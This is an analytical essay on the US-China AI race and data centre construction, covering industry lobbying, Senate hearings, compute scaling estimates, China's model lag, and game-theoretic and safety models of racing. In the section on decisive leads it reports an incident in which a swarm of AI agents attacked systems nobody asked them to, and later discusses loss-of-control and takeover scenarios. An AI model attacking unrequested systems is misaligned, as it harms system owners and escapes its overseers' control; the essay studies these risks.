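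The target of a hundred gigawatts a year is about double what America added in 2024 but less than a quarter of what China added, so meeting it would slow the growth of the gap between them without closing it. The annual target is also ten times the total planned capacity of the Stargate project. Lehane explained that it would cover ordinary demand and the replacement of retiring power plants as well as AI, so it is far too broad to measure what the AI race requires.

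Lehane asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, stockpile copper and other materials, and speed up new transmission lines and grid connections. He also asked for standard permits for data centre campuses that use advanced cooling, and for faster environmental reviews that take national security into account. Most of these measures would lower OpenAI's costs or shorten its waits, though some, such as new transmission lines, would also help other electricity users.

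Both companies were writing before most local bans existed, and were mainly concerned with slow approvals, equipment shortages and the grid. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed faster permits and warned that a shortage of power could force American developers overseas and expose their technology to adversaries. It also called for strict export controls. Its witness at a Senate hearing that December, Chhabra (2025), called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. By that account, the race is a reason to build more, but restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking tools would be more effective.

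### In Congress

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has given the companies their most prominent platform as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. In May 2025 he held a hearing where executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD said America was ahead but needed more infrastructure and more AI chip exports to stay there, according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz that China was not far behind. Cruz said afterwards that losing the AI race would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Altman had asked Congress in 2023 to license advanced AI systems. Tampa Free Press' *US Warned* reports that at the 2025 hearing he instead presented regulation as the main threat to America's advantage and asked for faster data centre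 construction.

That September, Kratsios defended the Action Plan before one of the committee's subcommittees. He had been a managing director at Scale AI, a data company, between Trump's two terms, according to Tech Policy Press' *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (2025). Steidler's *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement* reports that Cruz used the hearing to announce a package of bills building on the plan.

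The race argument spreads easily to neighbouring subjects, as the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of 30 July 2026 shows. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, convened it as a subcommittee chairman. It was about communications networks, but in the committee's announcement, *Intelligent Networks* (2026), Cruz said that the United States was "in an AI race with China" whose outcome would set the global standard for generations.

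The broadband industry's witness applied the argument to cables. *Written Testimony of Jonathan Spalter* (Spalter, 2026) called permitting the largest obstacle to "AI-ready connectivity" and described a Minnesota city that demanded a $63,000 permit fee, plus further charges, for one block of fibre. Spalter said authorities seldom refuse permits outright and the main difficulty is delay. The three bills Spalter asked Congress to pass concern federal land, railway crossings and broadband permits. None would lift a moratorium on data centres, and obstacles to laying fibre only indirectly impede their construction.

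In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, Ramzanali (2026), a former deputy director for strategy at the White House science office, disagreed with the push to remove local controls. Ramzanali told the subcommittee that companies were building data centres without any coherent system of public control. The testimony proposes federal standards on emissions and cooling, and a minimum fee that companies would pay to towns willing to host data centres. Towns could still impose moratoriums, because there is "no need for every municipality in the country to accept data centers". This directly challenges the capacity premise. Ramzanali also called the AI boom an investment bubble, with trillions of dollars invested in pursuit of tens of billions in revenue. If so, some of the data centres that local limits block might never have paid for themselves.

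Cruz was still making the race argument in December 2026, when he used it to defend Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, against criticism from both parties over the alleged diversion of its chips to China. "We will lose the AI race without NVIDIA", he said, according to *You are not a China hawk if you're taking a chainsaw* (2026). Democrats had just won the Senate, so Cruz is likely to lose the committee chair when the new Congress meets in January.

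The change of majority won't necessarily end use of the argument, since two of its supporters, Warner and Fetterman, are Democrats. Other Democrats favour building under certain conditions. A plan from the office of Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would have AI companies offset the damage they cause and strengthen the public systems they strain. It would also use industry money for worker training, including union apprenticeships.

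### Advocacy groups and who pays for them

The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which started in November 2025, includes companies that would gain from data centre construction in different ways. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) names among its members Google, Meta, Microsoft, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the data centre operators Digital Realty and QTS, the oil company ExxonMobil, and several power companies. Its stated aims include jobs, prosperity and security "in the AI race against China". Its chairs are Kyrsten Sinema, a former independent senator from Arizona, and Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana.

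The coalition has taken this national argument into local zoning. Plautz and Snider (2025), in *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle*, report that its arrival annoyed some local politicians who have to approve projects. In October 2025 Sinema told a meeting that Chandler, Arizona, could still decide how and when new AI data centres would be built. According to a copy of the story on the Arizona Technology Council's website, the implied threat was that federal authority might soon override local rules. Pinnacle West, which backs the coalition, owns Arizona's largest electric utility.

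The American Edge Project, which Chambliss and Conrad advise, is older, and its early funding is better documented. It received a single donation between December 2019 and October 2020, according to the tax filing in *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. Competition Policy International's *Meta Donated to Lobby to Fight Antitrust Bills* puts the donation at $4 million. The Tech Transparency Project concluded that the donor was Facebook, now Meta, which had told the Washington Post around that time that it was a contributor. The filing doesn't show who funds the group in 2026.

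In those years the group opposed bills to regulate large technology companies and ran advertisements warning that the bills would hand America's technological dominance to foreign adversaries. It later campaigned against AI regulation. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* counted more than 150 advertisements over five months, costing $150,000 to $190,000. They repeatedly claimed that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. The senators' article against data centre bans makes a similar argument.

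A third group, Build American AI, began a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin in August 2026, ahead of the 2027 state legislative sessions. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that it has also set up a political fund, Building the Future, to support candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who don't. The group calls for leading the world in AI and also promises to protect families and the environment. It recommends Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states, even though many Georgia counties have adopted moratoriums or bans.

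Companies speaking directly to residents often don't mention China. In the last months of 2025, Meta spent $6.4 million on advertisements featuring data centres in small towns in Iowa and New Mexico. The advertisements promised jobs and rural renewal, according to Bonifield's *Meta data centers ad campaign*. Meta presumably thinks that residents deciding whether to accept a data centre care more about jobs than about competition with China.

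### Building unions

Data centres offer construction unions work, a reason to support them that has little to do with China. Lehane's letter to the White House cites an estimate that OpenAI's building plans over five years would require a fifth of the country's existing skilled trades workers, such as specialised electricians and mechanics. Building a data centre also employs far more people than running it. When Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in data centres in Texas and New York, it expected 2,400 construction jobs and about 800 permanent ones.

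There is little evidence of a formal alliance between unions and the AI industry. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, described a "labor coalition" as the industry's response to Sanders's moratorium bill, and said that Altman had reportedly joined in a statement. Even if the report is right, unions and the industry want somewhat different things. If a moratorium moves a project from a unionised state to a non-union one, America's position in the race doesn't change, but union members in the first state may lose the work. Unions also care who builds the data centres and on what terms. Biden promised high labour standards in his order, while Trump's permitting order has no labour provisions.

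### The charge of self-interest

Critics think the companies are using China to get what they already wanted. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, calls China an "all-purpose bogeyman" used to argue against slowing down, and cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to portray the country as a technological threat. The financial interests are large. Anthropic wants permits for an industry in which it is investing $50 billion, and the power companies in the AI Infrastructure Coalition would sell the electricity. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

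Advocates can fairly reply that an interest doesn't make a claim false. The amount of generating capacity China added in 2024 doesn't depend on whether OpenAI or a university reports it. Biden, who was about to leave office, had no comparable commercial stake when he made the argument. Opponents have interests too, including the value of their homes. Companies also sometimes give up business for their position. Chhabra testified that Anthropic had stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, which presumably lost it some customers.

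A company's self-interest is a stronger reason to doubt its claims when outsiders can't check them. Lehane wrote that the first $1 trillion of AI investment could add more than 5% to economic growth over three years, citing an internal OpenAI analysis. Anthropic based its 50-gigawatt estimate partly on its own research, but it also cited outside forecasts that readers can compare, so its estimate deserves more trust.

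An advocate's interests also seem to influence which remedy they propose. AMD sells AI chips, and its chief executive appeared at the 2025 hearing where industry witnesses asked for more chip exports to beat China. Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls for the same purpose. Both companies want more data centres in America, which would benefit a company that sells chips as well as one that needs computing power. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that construction is the only way to protect America's lead.

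## Does more compute produce a lead in AI?

More compute gives a developer more capable AI, other things being equal. The length of the resulting lead is harder to estimate, because a rival with less compute also improves every year.

### How training compute becomes capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, buying better chips and training for longer. Epoch AI thinks scale accounts for most of the progress in AI over that time.

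Capability rises much more slowly than compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. Its best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, while compute kept multiplying. Each gain of the same size therefore takes several times as much compute as the one before. A developer with 10% more compute than its rival would probably see no benefit, while a tenfold advantage could matter a great deal.

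Training compute doesn't explain all of the rise. The rate of 14 points a year began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability gained only 6 points a year. Some developers also get far more from their compute than others. In Epoch AI's data, the American company xAI used about 88 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, released a month earlier, and the two models scored about the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the compute, though both compute figures are speculative.

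### What else compute is for

Training the final model takes only part of a developer's compute. Researchers test ideas on smaller models before a large training run, so a developer with more chips can test more ideas at once. Running models for customers takes another large share and brings in money for more chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

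Companies increasingly use computing power to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks over many steps. A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

AI agents could make a compute advantage self-reinforcing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. If so, the many smaller data centres that run models matter to the race, as well as the few giant campuses that train them.

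The market version of the argument depends mainly on this capacity for running models, but a fixed stock of chips can do more each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance falls five- to tenfold a year, partly through competition and partly through better chips and algorithms. A country can therefore serve AI of last year's quality to many more people without building anything, though users tend to want AI of this year's quality.

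### How a follower catches up with less

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, through better algorithms or data, which is usually called algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three similar estimates of its rate. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated about threefold a year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed fourfold.

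Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. That paper tracks the least compute that anyone has used to reach each level of capability. The figure of 60 depends on subjective weights for the different levels, so it deserves less trust than the lower estimates. But the measure suits a race, because a follower is matching results that it knows are possible, and can often read how the leader got them.

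If the compute needed to match an AI result falls by a factor of three each year, it drops to a ninth of the original after two years, or to a hundredth if the yearly factor is ten. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, far outscored the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. A country therefore can't keep a lead by holding on to a large stock of old chips. It has to keep reaching new results first.

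### Turning a compute gap into time

A simple formula shows roughly how much time a compute advantage buys. Suppose two countries use the same methods and both multiply their training compute by *g* every year, and the leader has *k* times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown *k*-fold, which takes

lag in years = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

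where ln is the natural logarithm. With a fivefold gap and growth of 4.5 a year, the lag is 1.61 / 1.50, or about 1.07 years. Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold growth makes it exactly one year. The institute's range for that estimate, four- to sixfold, gives 14 to 11 months.

The lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so each additional unit of compute extends the lead by less. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold gap gives a one-year lead, but a two-year lead requires a 25-fold gap.

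A compute advantage lasts longer when everyone's compute grows more slowly. Since 2020 the length of training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months by around 2027. If nothing replaces that contribution, growth in training compute will fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and the same fivefold gap will amount to a lead of 15 months. If growth fell to 2.5 times a year, the rate at which the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing, the lead would be 21 months.

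Algorithmic progress shortens the lag. If both countries also become three times as efficient each year, the follower's effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3), and a follower that starts fivefold behind reaches the leader's current level in about seven months. The table gives the lag in months for several gaps and growth rates.

| Leader's advantage | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 15× a year (5× compute, 3× algorithms) |
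|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 5× | 21 | 12 | 7 |
| 10× | 30 | 17 | 10 |

Even with algorithms added, the formula is crude. It assumes that the two countries have equally good data and researchers and that the gap between them stays constant. It leaves out copying, and it works only if *k* compares the right things.

Chinese developers can copy American models through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies have accused them of doing this improperly since early 2026, but Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the industry widely accepts the technique. Either way, distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's compute. Some of what a new American data centre produces would reach China within months, so building more data centres may lengthen the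 lead by less than the formula implies.

For training, *k* should compare the largest training runs, but advocates usually talk about national totals. A country can have five times its rival's compute and still train no larger model if it divides the chips among many companies and millions of users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute is probably used outside the leading labs. A leading US developer that loses a planned site may therefore be able to rent chips that now do something else. This could become harder within a few years, because Epoch AI thinks the top labs may by then use a much larger share of the world's compute. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the total grows.

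### How far behind Chinese models are

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models matched American models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index an average of seven months later, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

In April 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older.

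Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it at least four months behind frontier US models, and probably six. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put the lag of open models, which anyone can download, at four to seven months. The institute's estimate at the start of 2025 was six to ten months. The gap may soon grow again. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. For late 2026, about six months is a reasonable central estimate, with a plausible range of four to nine.

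By other measures, the two countries look almost level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between their top models had "closed almost completely". Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it was around 3% by October. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the figure is Bloomberg's.

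A gap of a few percentage points on a test can still represent many months of progress, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Scores can't differ much on a test where every good model gets nearly full marks. Developers can also tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not.

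Kimi K3's standing against American models varies with the test. In July it entered Artificial Analysis' general index in third place, behind two American models. However, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. In *DAYJOB*, a test of difficult tax work by the data vendor Surge AI, Kimi K3 passed none of its attempts, while the best Chinese model passed 1.6% and the best American model 10.8%. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that developers in either country keep private.

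The observed lag of about six months is close to the seven months in the table for a fivefold compute gap with shared algorithmic progress. This doesn't confirm the formula, because the fivefold gap is only an illustration and the real lag also reflects distillation, data and skill.

### The objection from efficient Chinese models

Critics of the building boom point to how well Chinese developers have done with less computing. *The Open-Weight Advantage* argues that export controls backfired because Chinese developers, denied very large clusters of chips, improved their algorithms instead. DeepSeek's V4-Flash came within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on Artificial Analysis' index with far less computing, which suggests that giant data centres may be unnecessary. But Luna isn't OpenAI's best model. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family, was one of the two models that beat Kimi K3 in July.

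Defenders of large data centres reply that efficiency gains also help whoever has more compute. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third, a developer with five times as many chips as a rival can adopt it too and keep its fivefold advantage. Some methods may favour the larger developer. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports research in which most measured efficiency gains came from changes whose benefits grow with scale, such as the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But a news summary is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

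The behaviour of Chinese developers is better evidence that compute still matters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, so Moonshot evidently didn't think efficiency made scale pointless. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January 2026 officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and cited export controls on chips. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, but even that would show that they had a use for the chips.

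The weakness of this reply is that the leader can keep its advantage in compute while its lead in time shrinks. A fivefold advantage is worth twelve months when only compute grows, but seven when algorithms also improve threefold a year. Efficient Chinese models therefore show that a country can stay about half a year behind the frontier with much less compute, but not that it can get there first without giant data centres.

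A model half a year behind the leaders is good enough for some purposes. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model over the 30 days to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform where developers choose among many companies' models. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, but its figures suggest that more compute doesn't automatically bring more users. The premise that more compute produces a lead is weaker when the argument is about winning the market than when it is about reaching AGI first.

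### Chips and buildings

Limits on data centres restrict buildings, but a country's compute also depends on having chips to put in them and power to run the chips. The scarcest of these determines its total compute.

Megawatts are a rough guide to compute. Analysts often measure compute in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. By Epoch's figures, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus has about 640 per megawatt, a third more.

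In China, chips are scarcer than data centres. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Egypt Independent that Chinese developers "can't get the volume" from domestic chipmakers. More data centres would therefore do little for them. American developers can buy the best chips, but chips, memory and grid connections are all in short supply, and any of them could be the constraint at a given time.

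A ban on construction reduces American compute only when sites or power are scarcer than chips, because otherwise the chips' owner can install them in another building with spare power. Any reduction also comes late. Epoch AI and Anthropic both estimate that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the very large projects that communities blocked in 2026 would not have run at full size until 2028. Delay also has a benefit, since AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year. An owner who opens a year late and buys the chips then can get roughly 50% more computing for the same money, though a rival will have had a year's use of the older chips.

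## What is gained by being first, and what does racing cost?

The best American models are about half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. The value of that lead depends on what a country can do with it and on the dangers of racing to keep it.

### How a lead could become decisive

Developers already use AI to speed up work on their next models, and this loop could turn a small lead into a large one. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this loop. If the loop doubles the pace of research and a follower still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, that six-month lead will contain a year of progress at the old rate.

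A gap of that size might matter first in cyberattacks. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was warning about loss of control, but a government that could direct such a swarm would have a powerful weapon until its rivals built defences.

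Amodei has also argued that the United States needs better AI than China just to stay level militarily. Even if the two countries had equally good AI, he wrote in a passage reprinted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), China could probably put more talent and money into military uses, and its large industrial base could help it pull ahead in everything. Anthropic has since published two scenarios for 2028, and it wants democracies to be far ahead by then in the quality, use and worldwide distribution of AI because it thinks a neck-and-neck race would be destabilising.

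Dominating a nuclear power would take much more. In *The Manhattan Trap*, the researchers Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out that the leader's AI would have to leap ahead very fast and also undermine the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Faster research and the Hugging Face attacks are evidence of a useful advantage, but not of one nearly that large.

### What a follower can still do

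Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but asks what America is supposed to lead in. One country can have the best model while another has more robots, drones or factories that use AI. A drone also needs minerals, components, trained engineers and someone to build it. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it creates a specific gap, such as cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from. Amodei's point about China's industrial base supports this objection. If factories would decide a contest between countries with equally good models, they presumably still matter a lot when one country's models are six months ahead.

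Bauschard also accuses Amodei of fearing that American AI will escape control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. That is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) before he turns to military domination.

A follower can also steal the leader's work. Anyone who copies a trained model's internal numbers, called weights, gets the model without paying to train it, though they still need chips to run it. If China stole an American model this way, American data centres would have trained it for both countries. Katzke and Futerman note that key information leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project. Extreme security would be expensive and could drive away talented researchers.

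Senator Cruz has emphasised the prize of setting the world's technical standards, but winning it may depend as much on the price of a country's models as on their quality. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analysis by the American bank JPMorgan of two Chinese models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The analysis found that both were free to download and much cheaper to run than the best American models, though somewhat less capable. Developers who build on a model they can afford and modify have little reason to switch to one that is only a few months ahead.

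Adoption may matter even more. Katzke and Futerman think a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier if AI spreads gradually. According to figures that Chambliss and Conrad cite, more Chinese than American companies already use generative AI.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes American policy for relying on the "unspecified advantages" of getting to AGI first. That description fits most politicians' remarks, though Amodei does give examples. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that being first gives a temporary advantage in research and cyberattacks. A lead would settle the balance of power for decades only if advances from the research loop more than offset the effects of theft, copying and slow adoption, and nobody has shown that they will.

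### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Even if being first is valuable, a country might do better if neither side raced. Suppose two states each choose whether to build very powerful AI or hold back. The scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to race advocates make this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state scores higher by building, whatever its rival does. Swapping the two highest scores turns it into a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The table gives one state's scores in each game, and the rival's are symmetrical.

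| Game | The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Build | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Build | 3 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, the best choice depends on the rival: holding back wins by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back, and building wins by 2 to 0 if the rival builds. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the average scores are

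hold back: 4*p*

build: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

These are equal when *p* is two thirds. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival's restraint is higher than that, and build if it thinks the chance is lower.

Katzke and Futerman call the stag hunt a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. They score mutual restraint at 10, building alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With those scores, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one ninth. They conclude that states could cooperate even with imperfect checks on each other. The difference between two thirds and one ninth comes entirely from the scores.

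Which of the two games a state is playing depends on whether it would rather win alone than have nobody build, and that depends mostly on how dangerous winning is. If a safe victory is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and a disaster 0, a state that builds alone with a probability *d* of causing a disaster gets 4(1 − *d*) on average. This is less than 3 when *d* exceeds 25%. Two people who agree about China will therefore see different games if one puts the risk at 2% (a prisoner's dilemma) and the other at 40% (a stag hunt).

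Katzke and Futerman also give an example that favours building. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build, unless it thought that American restraint would bring the Chinese risk below 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

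Holding back is not the better choice in either game if the rival is sure to build. So anyone who uses the stag hunt to defend a national moratorium needs a reason to expect China to hold back too. Both games are also a poor fit for data centres. A state that stops construction keeps the data centres and models it already has, so its payoff wouldn't drop straight to 0. And most data centres do work unrelated to superintelligence, so building them doesn't make the rival's position intolerable.

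### Trading safety for speed

Racing may make a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

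A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one where no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* equally placed teams it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

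*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety, and halving the enmity doubles it.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when *μ* is 2, which means the range of abilities is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

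| Teams and enmity | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Disaster usually becomes more likely as more teams join the race. But adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows its own ability but not its rivals', and ability matters much more than risk-taking in determining who wins. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

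More surprisingly, ignorance of the teams' abilities is always safest in the model, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to take a desperate risk. When all abilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. At a higher level, the second team would gain by taking more risk to overtake it. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 lets the leader be completely safe.

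Advocates of building can use this, because in the model a long lead lets the leader be careful. But the argument depends on who the second team is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of technology companies racing one another for market share and investors' money, and Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. A lead over China doesn't give Anthropic time for precautions if OpenAI is a month behind. A national limit that slowed all American developers equally would leave the gaps between them about the same and shrink only their lead over China.

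The percentages in the table aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that cutting precautions raises the risk of disaster, and nobody has measured enmity or *μ* for real companies. The Hugging Face incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents in ways it didn't plan for, but it doesn't prove that competition caused the agents' behaviour. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

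### War and sabotage

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is extremely dangerous if, as its advocates assume, superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. AI would have to improve very fast to give such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. And if the makers kept control, the company or officials in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this could make a coup far more likely, so the United States might lose its own democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival.

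A rival that expects permanent subjection also has a reason to attack before the project is finished. It might target data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of avoiding a nuclear reply. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. They think America could avoid this danger only in three situations:

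- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence would mean, in which case they aren't racing either.
- It keeps the project secret, which is unlikely when the project needs enormous data centres.
- Its rivals think they may still win, which means a race so close that nobody has time for caution.

Security makes the problem worse. If China can steal the models, the American lead shrinks. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

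This criticism applies only to arguments that assume the winner gains a decisive advantage, so it counts heavily against Aschenbrenner's version of the race but hardly at all against Kimball's case for selling American technology. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But belief in a decisive advantage, which makes even a small loss of compute look intolerable, is also what makes the race most likely to end in war.

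*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on the threat of sabotage. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state begins an AI project that could let it dominate the others, its rivals can threaten to disable the project, for instance by cyberattack. If every state knows this, none has much to gain by starting. The three say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist and are not advocating attacks. If they are right, building more data centres wouldn't give a state a decisive lead, because rivals would intervene first.

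Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising because it makes both sides slow down, but they doubt it could halt AI progress for good and warn that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

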